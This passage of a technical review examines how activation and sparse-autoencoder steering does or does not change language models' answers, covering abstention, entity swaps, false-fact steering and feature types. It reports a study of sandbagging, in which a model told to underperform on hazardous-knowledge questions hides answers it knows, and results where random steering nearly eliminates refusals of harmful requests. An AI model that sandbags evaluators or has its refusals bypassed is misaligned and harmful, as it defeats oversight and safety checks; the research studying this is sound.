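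A single SAE feature may be too narrow to represent how familiar a name is to the model, so Che and Li also tried the difference between average activations on known and unknown names. In Gemma, removing this difference eliminated 61% of the natural gap in abstention, and installing it reproduced 27%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 7% and 89%. It was therefore easier to make Gemma stop declining than start, but much easier to make Llama start than stop. Other parts of Llama may compensate when an edit touches only one token, which would make removal look weaker than it is. Even so, the results don't support a general rule that abstention is easier to switch off than on.

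These counts don't measure whether the answers were right. Answers about unknown entities will nearly all be wrong, because an entity was labelled unknown when the model failed every fact it had to complete about it. When the model abstains less on such questions, it therefore invents more answers. Che and Li also cite a 2026 replication by Vicentino on a Qwen model, in which steering single features did not match the model's confidence more closely to its accuracy, and ablating several features increased hallucination.

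### When the prompt already discourages declining

Whether steering can make a model abstain depends on the prompt as well as the feature. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take images or video along with text, on 1,404 pairs of short physics simulations. In one video of each pair, the viewer can tell the outcome. In the other, a wall hides the crucial moment, or the video stops before a tumbling die or a falling ball has settled. The answer for this second video is missing in the strictest sense, since neither the weights nor the prompt determines it.

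They computed a steering direction by subtracting the average activation on answerable videos from the average on unanswerable ones. Adding this direction should make the model decline an answerable question, and subtracting it should make the model answer an unanswerable one. To check that the direction was not tied to one kind of scene, they always tested it on videos from a different dataset.

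Under the standard prompt, which did not mention declining to answer, adding the direction to Qwen3-VL-8B raised abstention on answerable videos only from 0% to 1%, while subtracting it cut abstention on unanswerable videos from 10% to 4%. When the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, adding the same direction raised abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 54%, and subtracting it cut abstention on unanswerable videos from 67% to 32%.

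Pramono and colleagues conclude that the standard prompt blocks abstention at the output but leaves the internal signal intact. The prompt may instead simply leave the model so far from abstaining that steering of normal strength rarely makes it abstain. The rise from 11% to 54% multiplies the odds of abstaining, p/(1 − p), by about 9.5. If the rate under the standard prompt was really 0.1%, which rounds to 0%, multiplying the odds by 9.5 gives a rate of 0.9%, which rounds to 1%. Suppression started from 10%, where a change is easier to see.

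The two other model families in the study fit this account. Gemma 4 E4B declined 3% of the answerable questions under the standard prompt before steering and 17–20% after. LLaVA-Video-7B went from 13% to at least 50%. Steering could add more abstention in models that already declined more often, though three models are limited evidence for this pattern. The one-way result holds for Qwen under one prompt at the strengths tested. Subtracting the direction reduced abstention under the standard prompt in all three families.

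When a model answers an unanswerable question, it usually makes up evidence. Pramono and colleagues classified about 100 unsupported answers from each of six unsteered models. Depending on the model, between 87% and 99% of these answers described something the video did not show.

### Getting a held answer out

A model may know a fact but fail to recall it when the question uses an unfamiliar name. For example, it may be unable to give the genre of the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" when the question calls it "BFP4F", even though it can when the question uses the usual title. Che and Li used 500 such pairs to test whether a signal of familiarity brings out the answer. Using the common name in the question raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points.

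They then kept the rare name in the prompt and copied in activations from the run with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the name, recovered almost the full gain (10.6 points). Copying only the known-entity feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, or one question out of 500. The whole vector carries information about which game the question is about, which later layers can use to look up the genre, while the feature indicates at most that the name is familiar. They did not push the feature past its natural values in this test, but a stronger signal of familiarity would still not identify the game.

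In other cases the model knows perfectly well what the question is about and gives a wrong answer because someone has told it to. Safety researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and worry that a model could hide dangerous abilities from its evaluators this way. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, tested whether steering could undo it. The model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and the test was 1,000 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from a benchmark called WMDP. With an ordinary system prompt the model scored 58.6%, and with a prompt that told it to underperform, 15.6%. The study picked 15 SAE features by hand (five related to sandbagging, five to expertise and five to neither), steered with each in both directions at two strengths, and computed

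recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

The best recovery was about 25%, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 26%, hardly better than the 25% that random guessing among four options scores on average. A model that merely stopped following the instruction and answered at random would show a recovery of 22%. The unsteered score of 15.6% is well below chance, so the model must be recognising many of the right answers and avoiding them.

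Features related to sandbagging, deception or awareness of being evaluated did slightly better than unrelated ones, but the results were mixed. Several expertise features that were expected to help had no significant effect at any strength, while a feature for Japanese emoticons did help, for no apparent reason. One reader asked how much a random vector of the same kind would recover at the same layer and on the same questions, which the post doesn't report. The five unrelated features serve as a partial control, but at least one feature with no connection to the task worked, so the steering could be doing nothing more specific than adding noise. Earlier work had recovered hidden abilities by adding noise to weights or activations, and according to the post, SAE steering is less effective than that.

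Readers also objected that the measure ignored invalid outputs (refusals and gibberish). The reply was that refusals made up only 1–2% of outputs in most cases, and that leaving out gibberish did change the results but shouldn't matter when the aim is to count correct answers. It does matter if the invalid outputs are also removed from the total. A model with 200 correct answers out of 1,000 scores 20%, but if the study discards 200 other outputs as gibberish, the same 200 correct answers give a score of 25%.

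Adding a sentence to the user's message to tell the model that it was now in deployment, not in an evaluation, and need not worry about being shut down worked better than steering with the features. The model evidently had many of these answers, so a lack of them can't explain why steering recovered so few. The study used one feature at a time, in one layer, at strengths of ±0.5 and ±1.0, and these features may have had little to do with how the model followed the instruction to underperform. A model told to do badly may also differ from one that learnt in training to hide its abilities, and according to the post, the added sentence probably would not fool a model competent at sandbagging.

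## Removing one answer and installing another

How hard it is to replace one answer with another depends largely on where the new answer's logit starts.

Suppose a model's top answer, the incumbent, has a logit of 8, a rival answer that the model has also learned has a logit of 6, and 1,000 other tokens each have a logit of 0. Softmax gives the incumbent 68% of the probability, the rival 9%, and the other tokens the remaining 23% combined. Lowering the incumbent's logit by more than 2 puts the rival first, and the edit needs no information about the rival. The rival then appears every time if the software always picks the top token, but at most 29% of the time if it samples, even with the incumbent removed completely.

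Now give the rival a logit of 0, like the rest. Removing the incumbent leaves 1,001 tokens with about 0.1% each. To give the rival half the probability, an edit must raise its logit by z, where

e^z = 1,000, so z = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9

With the incumbent still at 8, the rival would need a logit of ln(1,000 + e⁸) ≈ 8.3. Suppression therefore reduces the required push by only 1.4, and the rest has to favour this one token. If the software always picks the top token, the rival only has to pass the highest of the other 1,000. A tiny push would be enough if they were all tied, but real logits aren't. If they varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the highest would typically be about 3.2.

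An edit unrelated to the question can still remove the incumbent. Suppose the edit adds an independent random number, with a standard deviation of 3, to every logit. The highest logit among the 1,000 other tokens is then about 9.7 on average, and the incumbent loses first place about 70% of the time. Any particular one of the other tokens takes first place only about 0.07% of the time.

### Swapping one entity for another

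*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the swap that changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

They found the features for each step with a cross-layer transcoder. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*, this is a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers from sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. If aₖ holds the feature activations at layer k, the reconstructed output of layer l is

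ŷₗ = Σ_{k≤l} W_{k→l} aₖ

where W_{k→l} contains the directions that layer-k features write into layer l. Changing one feature can therefore alter the stream at many depths.

When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. The rest of the computation still promoted naming a capital, so the replacement came from a short list of candidates instead of the whole vocabulary. When the researchers inhibited the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave words that were not capitals.

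The researchers took the California features from the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas, then activated them on the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the Texas features. Features for places that are not US states also changed the answer, but had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit the circuit less naturally.

These were success cases. The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The swap shows that steering can install a specified answer, but not how often it works.

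Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measured one. They ran swaps of this kind on Gemma-2-2B, using a public transcoder with about 2.5 million features and four sets of two-step questions:

- the capital of the state containing a given city (50 states, 2,450 ordered pairs)
- the author of the book in which a character appears (10 characters, 90 pairs)
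- the founder of the company that makes a product (12 products, 132 pairs)
- the first name of the painter of a painting (10 paintings, 90 pairs)

For each entity, they computed an attribution graph and then measured its features on four or five related prompts. They grouped the features by the word each one responded to or appeared to promote, with groups such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". Each group belonged to one of three fields: the input (the city), the intermediate step (the state) or the answer (the capital).

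In a swap, they suppressed the features of the source entity, whose answer the model was about to give, and amplified those of the target. If fᵢ is a feature's recorded activation and dᵢ the direction it writes at some layer, the edit there is

x′ = x − 2 Σ_{source} fᵢdᵢ + 20 Σ_{target} fⱼdⱼ

The matched random control used the same number of features, with the same spread over layers, but drawn from outside every labelled group. The draw was repeated three times for each pair, and the random features went through both halves of the edit.

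| Domain | Labelled: old answer gone | Labelled: new answer appears | Random: old answer gone | Random: new answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 92.8% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 64.4% | 6.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 23.5% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

Random features removed the old answer in 74–88% of swaps but almost never produced the new one. In three of the four domains, they removed the old answer more often than the labelled features did. A high suppression rate is therefore no evidence that the chosen features are responsible for the answer.

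The labelled features may have suppressed less because they came from questions of the same kind. Amplifying another novel's features could keep the model on the task of naming an author, which leaves the old author among the candidates. Random features seem to disrupt that task more often. Birardi and Paulo counted the pairs in which the logits of both answers fell at the first token and the target did not overtake the source. This happened in 19–39% of pairs with random features, even after a search for the best strength, and in 2–19% with labelled ones.

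Suppression was harder with paintings, where the old first name survived in 62% of labelled swaps. In a swap from "Girl with a Pearl Earring" to "Guernica", the researchers suppressed 88 features and amplified 195, but "Johannes" was back at about 50% two tokens later and "Pablo" never reached 5%.

When a swap fails, the model can replace the old answer with another wrong one. A swap from Vermont to Kansas made the model name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas but not its capital. A swap from Kansas to New Hampshire produced Oklahoma City. When the researchers swapped Windows for the Oculus headset, the Microsoft answer disappeared, but the model wrote "Rift", the name of a product, instead of the founder's name, Palmer. The amplified features were about the right company but did not specify its founder.

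### Coverage against specificity

According to Birardi and Paulo, an edit can remove an answer if it reaches enough of the source's circuit, but to install one it has to use features that encode that specific answer. They give three reasons: a negative multiplier acts on a feature regardless of what it encodes, random sets of features are enough to suppress an answer, and a new answer has to outrank every other candidate.

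The third reason repeats the logit arithmetic and holds up well. The second is the finding that needs explaining, and it fits badly with the idea of coverage. The random features came from outside every labelled group, so they should have missed most of the circuit that the labelled features were meant to cover. Disruption describes the result better, because a large enough disturbance anywhere upstream can eliminate the top answer's lead, as random noise did in the example with 1,000 tokens.

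The experiment also can't show how much of this disruption came from the negative half of the edit, because every run amplified other features by a factor of 20 at the same time. For ten US pairs, the researchers measured how far steering moved the output distribution from the original (the KL divergence) at three amplification strengths, then fitted straight lines. Extended to zero amplification, the lines give values from 5.1 to 13.7. In 30 observations, no swap succeeded at a KL divergence of 12 or above. This is indirect evidence that the negative half may do a lot of damage by itself, but zero lies outside the range of the measurements and the lines may not hold there.

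The multiplier of −2 is a further problem. The explanation in the paper's appendix is that it drives a feature's contribution close to zero. By the description of the method, however, the edit adds −2 times the contribution to what is already there:

fᵢdᵢ − 2fᵢdᵢ = −fᵢdᵢ

Adding −2 times a feature's contribution reverses the feature at its original strength, whereas adding −1 times the contribution would remove it. If the software replaces the contribution with −2 times its value, the reversal is twice as strong. Suppose some features supply the incumbent answer's entire logit of 8. Ablating them leaves the incumbent at 0, level with the other tokens, while reversing them sends it to −8 and also pushes down everything else those features promoted. The suppression rates may therefore be higher than plain ablation would achieve. Lindsey and colleagues also inhibited features by clamping them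 to a negative multiple of their original value, so their results don't isolate the effect of removal either.

Birardi and Paulo write that labelled features hit the target 5 to 20 times as often as random ones, but their table gives ratios of 6.8 for US capitals and 47 for products, and none for the two domains where random features never hit. The random rate for US capitals is also in doubt. It is 4.6% for single draws, but 0.7% when the researchers keep the best of three draws and search for a better strength. Keeping the best of several attempts can't lower the success rate, so either the two figures were scored differently or one of them is wrong. A third figure, for the random features before the strength search, is 0.2%. All three are far below the labelled rate, as the argument requires.

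The reported share of swaps that removed the old answer without installing the new one has a similar flaw. It is 63% for US pairs, 66% for books, 44% for products and 36% for paintings. The figure for books is higher than the 64% of book pairs in which the old answer disappeared at all.

### How much a better edit recovers

The labelled results above come from a crude edit that uses all three fields and amplifies the target by 20. Birardi and Paulo also tried all seven combinations of the fields and searched for a better strength when a swap failed.

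| New answer appears | US capitals | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields, amplified by 20 | 31.4% | 6.7% | 23.5% | 4.4% |
| Best single subset for the whole domain | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% | 6.7% |
| Best subset for each pair | 69.8% | 76.7% | 41.7% | 13.3% |
| Best subset and strength for each pair | 72.8% | 77.8% | 41.7% | 18.9% |
| Random features, best draw and strength | 0.7% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |

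Most of the gain in the first step comes from leaving out the input field. Features for the city or the character mainly represent what the model has read, and amplifying them interferes with the answer. In the books domain, this change alone raised the success rate from about 7% to 67%.

Much of the gap between suppression and installation in the earlier table therefore comes from a badly chosen edit. With the best edits, US successes reach 72.8%, so suppression can exceed installation by at most 27 percentage points there. In the books domain, the best edits installed the new author more often (77.8%) than the crude edit removed the old one (64.4%). Random features did not narrow the gap.

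Steering can install an answer that the model initially ranks very low, provided that the features encode it. In one successful swap, from Nike to Tesla, "Elon" rose from rank 5,933 to first, with a probability of 0.82. Another, from Holden Caulfield to Katniss Everdeen, gave "Suzanne" a probability of about 0.95, and the model went on to name *The Hunger Games*.

However, picking the best edit for each pair inflates these rates. The seven subsets succeeded on between 8% and 44% of US pairs. Seven independent attempts at those rates would produce at least one success on 85% of pairs, so much of the rise to 69.8% could come from more tries. Picking the best edit also requires knowing the wanted answer in advance. The best subset depended mostly on the target state, so an experimenter might choose one subset per target and reuse it, which would be a fairer test.

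The random control had three draws rather than seven subsets, but that can't account for the whole difference. Seven independent draws would succeed at least once on 28% of pairs if the success rate per draw were 4.6%, and on under 2% of pairs if it were 0.2%.

A smaller test, in which Austin was always the target, separates the choice of features from the number of features. The researchers used each of the 49 other states as the source and took the Austin side from one of several sets:

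- Automatic labels reached Austin from 40 states, with about 97 amplified features per run.
- A set of 22 features that a person had chosen and labelled reached it from 38 states, with four amplified features per run.
- The same 22 features with their labels shuffled reached it from none.
- The 100 features with the greatest influence in the attribution graph reached it from 6, and the top 200 from only one.

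Four well-chosen features worked about as well as 97 chosen automatically. The comparison with the most influential features is less clean, because those were all injected together, while the researchers could choose a subset of the labelled sets. In an earlier run, they also divided the influential features by label and kept the best subset, and the top 200 then produced the answer Austin for 82% of states. About 90% of the 21 most influential features were also in the labelled groups, so knowing how to divide the features seems to have mattered as much as having them.

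The success criterion was lenient. A swap counted if the output contained the full target or any substantial word of it, or if the first token was part of the target. "Mark" was enough for Mark Zuckerberg. Read literally, the first-token test means an output beginning with "in" would count as Lincoln, because "Lincoln" contains those letters. One run in the paintings domain counted as a success even though "Claude" peaked at about 6% and "Georges", the old answer, still dominated.

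Birardi and Paulo adopted this rule after they checked by hand the outputs that a stricter rule had counted as failures and found that most were correct. They do not describe a similar check of the successes. They scored every condition by the same rule, so the advantage of labelled features over random ones is probably real. A stricter rule would lower the installation rates and so widen the gap between installation and suppression.

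The capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska could rarely be installed, whatever the source. The researchers suggest this is because the model gave these capitals a low probability even without steering, and often did not rank them first. Features taken from a question that the model can't answer reliably may not carry the answer. Gemma-2-2B may lack the answer "Montpelier" for Vermont, or it may have the answer but retrieve it only occasionally.

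Stronger amplification did not help. Most successes in the strength search came at multipliers near 2.4 or 6.9, well below the default of 20. Raising the multiplier to 50, 100 and 200 produced no new successes among 80 pairs that had nearly succeeded, and swaps that had worked at 20 got steadily worse. At 200, one frequent token from the amplified set typically dominated the output. Some swaps that failed at 20 worked with weaker amplification. Of 42 failures with Oklahoma City as the target, 37 succeeded at 5.

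The tools can also cause a swap to fail. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of their test prompts. They warn that the replacement may use different mechanisms from the original model. The attribution graphs treat attention as fixed, whereas attention was free to change during the swaps. Birardi and Paulo say they can't tell whether the poor results on products and paintings come from their grouping, the graphs or the transcoder.

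### Refusal under a random feature

Random features can also remove a general habit such as refusing harmful requests. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and looked for a feature that would make the models refuse. They added its direction to the residual stream at one layer, at every token except the first, and compared it with a random feature from the SAE.

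Steering with a random feature almost eliminated refusals, but raising the refusal rate required a particular feature. On 572 harmful requests drawn from several collections, Qwen3-1.7B refused 41.7% without steering, 66.7% with the refusal feature and 0.3% with the random one. The rates for Qwen3-4B were 76.0%, 93.0% and 1.2%.

He and colleagues counted a refusal whenever the output contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so broken text counted as not refusing. The random result therefore doesn't mean that the models began to help with harmful requests. They interpret the collapse as a sign of indiscriminate disruption, and their results for the refusal feature support this. As they increased its strength, refusals of harmful requests rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero. A direction that promotes refusal is unlikely to have started promoting compliance at higher strengths.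 The model probably could no longer write a proper refusal, but confirming this would require counting usable answers.

### What each direction costs

If suppression can succeed by breaking things, one might expect it to damage the model more than inducing a behaviour does. The figures in *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) mostly go the other way. The study includes two existing steering methods, Act and LinEAS, which shift each activation so that its distribution on one set of texts matches its distribution on another. The map for each coordinate a has the form

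a → αa + β

Act computes α and β layer by layer from a formula, while LinEAS learns them for all layers together. In separate tests, the researchers steered models to mention an object, such as a balloon or a church, and to avoid toxic language. A language model judged both outcomes.

| Model and method | Edit | Outputs with the concept | Perplexity on WikiText | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
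| Gemma-2-2B, Act | induce an object | 2→71% | 32.3→91.2 | 55→47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Act | suppress toxicity | 34→8% | 32.3→32.4 | 55→52% |
| Gemma-2-2B, LinEAS | induce an object | 2→54% | 32.3→55.4 | 55→50% |
| Gemma-2-2B, LinEAS | suppress toxicity | 34→10% | 32.3→32.4 | 55→52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LinEAS | induce an object | 4→29% | 24.2→44.9 | 56→50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LinEAS | suppress toxicity | 27→10% | 24.2→25.5 | 56→55% |

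Using Act on Gemma to induce an object nearly tripled the model's perplexity on ordinary encyclopaedia text (WikiText), while using it to suppress toxicity hardly changed that perplexity. The perplexity of the model's own writing also rose more when steering induced an object (from 6.6 to 11.2) than when it suppressed toxicity (from 27.1 to 27.5).

The two tests differ in more than whether they induce or suppress a concept. Most outputs were free of toxicity before steering, so a map fitted to move text from toxic to non-toxic comments may have little to change in encyclopaedia articles. Almost no output mentioned a balloon beforehand, so adding one to every text is a larger change. The results also varied widely between objects. A cleaner comparison would induce and suppress the same concept, starting from a set of texts of which about half contain it. Mentioning a balloon somewhere in a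 text is also much easier than giving a particular word as the answer to a question.

Suppression sometimes damaged the model's other abilities. Dixon and colleagues proposed a variant of Act that gives more weight to training examples with a stronger influence on the concept. When they used it to suppress toxicity in Llama, the MMLU score fell from 56% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The judge still found 18% of outputs toxic, down from 27%. LinEAS reduced toxicity further and left the MMLU score almost unchanged.

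### Steering towards a false fact

An informal experiment in the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* tried to make models state a specific falsehood. The caracara is a falcon. The steering vector was meant to make Gemma 3 models call it an owl, and came from a single pair of sentences that called the bird an owl and a hawk:

v = (activation at "owl") − (activation at "hawk")

The steered models were asked what type of bird a caracara is at increasing strengths of this vector, and the test counted the answers that contained "owl". It also included five simple Python questions. A strength was useful if the model answered "owl" and could still write code.

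Smaller models had a range of useful steering strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent before they began to give the false answer. Two further questions, tested only on the three smallest models, set Sydney against Canberra and Venus against Mercury. The useful range again shrank as the models grew, though the planet question was unexpectedly easy.

The logit example suggests one reason the bird question was hard. The vector contrasts "owl" with "hawk", so there is no obvious reason it would lower the logit for "falcon", which "owl" still has to overtake. The vectors for the other two questions did subtract the correct answer. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests another reason, which is that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy. This would make a single vector easier to override.

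Neither explanation has been tested directly. The post doesn't report how often "falcon" disappeared, so the experiment can be used to compare model sizes but not to compare suppression with installation. It also doesn't include a question whose right answer is "owl", which would show whether the vector could bring out the word at all. Readers suggested steering at more layers and using more varied questions, and one suspected that the vector pushed larger models into states they never normally reach. The author agreed that the method was simple and thought that a specific false fact was probably an unusually hard target, which left the trend with model size as the main worry.

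Larger models can be easier to steer in some respects. At the best steering strengths, He and colleagues got Qwen3-4B to refuse 90–95% of harmful requests, compared with 40–77% for Qwen3-1.7B. Two sizes of one model family can't establish a trend, but refusal only requires changing how the model responds, whereas getting it to answer "owl" requires displacing a fact.

Every successful entity swap also installed a falsehood, because it made the model give the wrong capital, author, founder or painter. The swaps used features from several layers, taken from questions whose true answer was the target, whereas the owl vector came from one pair of false sentences. Birardi and Paulo tested only Gemma-2-2B and list a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model among the next ones to try, so it remains open whether better-chosen features would also work where the owl vector failed.

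## Posture features and content features

Refusals are worded much the same whatever the request, so a single steering vector can produce one on every prompt. But the right answer depends on the question, so no vector chosen in advance can contain every right answer.

On this account, the features that steer well are posture features, which control whether the model copies a document, relies on memory, hedges or declines. Clamping one doesn't change the facts the model has stored. Clamping a content feature, such as one for California or hair, pushes the output towards that thing whatever the user asked.

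"Posture" is a descriptive label, and a brief literature search found no established use of the word in this sense. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, come closest when they call steering a "dispositional modulator" rather than a "propositional injector". The term needs a definition that researchers can check independently of how well a feature steers, because the explanation would be circular if they called something a posture feature just because it steered well.

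### What one vector can do across many questions

Adding a small vector αv at some layer changes the logit of token t on question q by roughly

Δz_t(q) ≈ α g_t(q) · v

where g_t(q) measures how sensitive that logit is to the residual stream at that layer. After the last layer, g_t(q) is just the model's stored vector for token t, apart from a final rescaling. The question has no influence on which tokens the edit favours. A vector added there can promote "Decca", but it can't promote "whatever the document says".

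Earlier in the network, g_t(q) depends on the question, because later layers combine the added vector with everything else in the stream. The same vector can then raise "Columbia" on one question and "London" on another. So a posture edit has to act early enough for later layers to turn the signal into a particular answer. Minder and colleagues set their source-switching direction at layer 16 of 32, which fits this.

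Let c(q) be the answer in the document and m(q) the answer in memory. A direction for copying should make

Δz_{c(q)}(q) − Δz_{m(q)}(q) > 0

on nearly every question, even though c(q) and m(q) are different words each time. A content direction raises the same few tokens on nearly every question.

### Personality traits and Marie Curie

Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. For each one they wrote five prompts to elicit the behaviour and five to elicit its opposite or something neutral, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. The steering vector was the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15. They compared steering with a prompt that told the model who or what it was, and had GPT-4.1 rate from 0 to 100 how strongly each response showed the target trait.

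| Group of behaviours | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They infer that steering can change the manner of a model's responses, but that adding a "Marie Curie vector" does not activate the model's stored information about her life unless her life has already come up in the context.

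The model has that knowledge, since it scored 89.1 when the prompt named the figure. The experiment therefore shows that these vectors were bad at retrieving knowledge the model already had. Every figure tested was one the model knew something about, so the experiment can't show what steering does when the knowledge is missing. The scores measure how well a response resembles the figure, not whether its biographical facts are right.

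The vectors may have been poor. Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15 and say that searching over layers might improve results for the groups that did badly. The successful entity swaps on Gemma-2-2B used features from several layers. Ten prompts may also be enough to separate an anxious voice from a calm one but not to capture a physicist's life and work. In a separate test, vectors built from more examples could be applied more strongly before the text became incoherent.

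The judge could also have favoured traits. Bas and Novak acknowledge that it may give caricatures high scores, and a response can be extremely neurotic without addressing the question. Across all behaviours, relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3.

The ranking of the groups is not stable either. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, archetypes and style rules peaked highest and personality traits peaked lower, the reverse of their order in the table. Public figures did worst in both comparisons.

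Hallucination showed one of the largest gains, with steering beating prompting by more than 60 points. This fits the posture account, since a model needs no knowledge to make things up. But prompting may have been a weak baseline, because a model may not respond well to an instruction to hallucinate, and the judge may have counted garbled claims as hallucinations. Misaligned behaviours as a group gained only about 2 points over prompting the same model. If the 60 points refer to that baseline too, steering must have scored lower than prompting on other behaviours in the group.

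### Input features and output features

Feature selection may explain some failures of steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate features that mainly respond to words in the prompt from features that mainly promote words in the output. They project each feature's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the listed token that ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and V is the size of the vocabulary, the score is the change that steering makes in

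(1 − r/V) p

A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

In two Gemma 2 models, high input scores were typical in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both. When Arad and colleagues dropped features with output scores below 0.1, the steering score on the AXBENCH benchmark rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting scored about 1.07 out of 2. Their scores without the filter were already well above the 0.191 and 0.140 previously reported for SAE steering on AXBENCH, so the filter accounts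 for only part of the improvement over those earlier results.

These results count against a simple version of the posture account, because the features that steered well were content features. A feature gets a high output score by promoting the same words regardless of context, and in most of the experiments, steering counted as successful if those words appeared in the text. Steering with the hair feature can add hair to any story, but it can't supply the colour of a particular person's hair.

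A posture feature has no fixed list of words to promote, so it should get a low output score, and a filter based on that score would discard it. The middle layers, where both scores are low, would be a natural place to look for posture features. Arad and colleagues did not test this.

An output can contain topic words without answering anything. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used three features of Qwen3-1.7B labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer, and wonder at the cosmos. They amplified all three while asking for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine, and instructions for changing a tyre. Words such as "consciousness" and "existence" appeared in 32 of 36 responses. Every response was badly repetitive, with about a third of the usual variety of words.

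Amplifying the philosophy feature alone at the same strength put these words into none of 45 responses. At twice the strength, which disturbed the residual stream about as much as the three features together, it put them into 25 of 45. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single feature inserted its vocabulary into 50–80% of such responses, while 83% of them had no heavy repetition. The effect therefore does not require broken text. The added words did not answer the user's question in either model.

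### Values and pointers

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) borrows the distinction between values and pointers from programming, which is closer to the distinction between content and posture. A value-like feature carries the same information in every prompt, such as a link to France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying whatever word followed an earlier pattern.

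The pointer-like features in Gemma-2-2B came from tasks with arbitrary rules. In one, the examples in the prompt show that "produce" together with "smell" means "find", and the model has to spot the two words in a new list and answer "find". A feature qualified if it was active on at least 90% of the examples and met a similar requirement within most groups of prompts. The value-like features came from a benchmark that tests whether an edit can change the country a model assigns to a city.

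Ablating the selected pointer-like features lowered task accuracy, though much less for some sets than for others. With one type of SAE, ablating nine of them cut accuracy on the word-pair task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. With another type of SAE, ablating five features for copying lowered accuracy only to 95.7%, against 98.3% for the control.

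Hoang and colleagues then removed each feature in many contexts and compared how the logits changed. They could classify 80 of the 239 pointer-like features they had selected across three SAEs and four tasks. The effects of 74 of these 80 were diffuse, meaning that no small set of directions accounted for them. Value-like features had low-dimensional effects more often, in 14–36% of the cases with enough data. Few features in either group pushed the logits in one consistent direction (3 of 239 pointer-like features and 25 of 10,632 value-like features).

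They conclude that a fixed vector may not be enough to control operations like copying. This is a problem for the posture account, which needs one setting to work on many questions. But the account also predicts scattered effects, since removing a copying feature should make "apple" less likely on one prompt and "car" less likely on the next. Measured token by token, the effect has no fixed direction, even if it always falls on the word the model was about to copy. The diffuse category therefore includes both this kind of effect and erratic ones. Measuring each effect relative to the word copied from that prompt would distinguish them.

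Ablation also shows only that the model needs these features to copy, not that amplifying them would make it copy when it would otherwise answer from memory. Steering with source-switching directions has had that effect, but nobody has established that those directions consist of features like these.

### When the vector prefers the letter C

An edit can shift the answers to hundreds of questions the same way because it favours an answer label. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* using NormBank, a collection of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. They built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters while keeping the vectors fixed. A vector towards "expected" should promote whichever letter now stands for "expected" if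 it represents the concept, but keep promoting C if it represents the letter.

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
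| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

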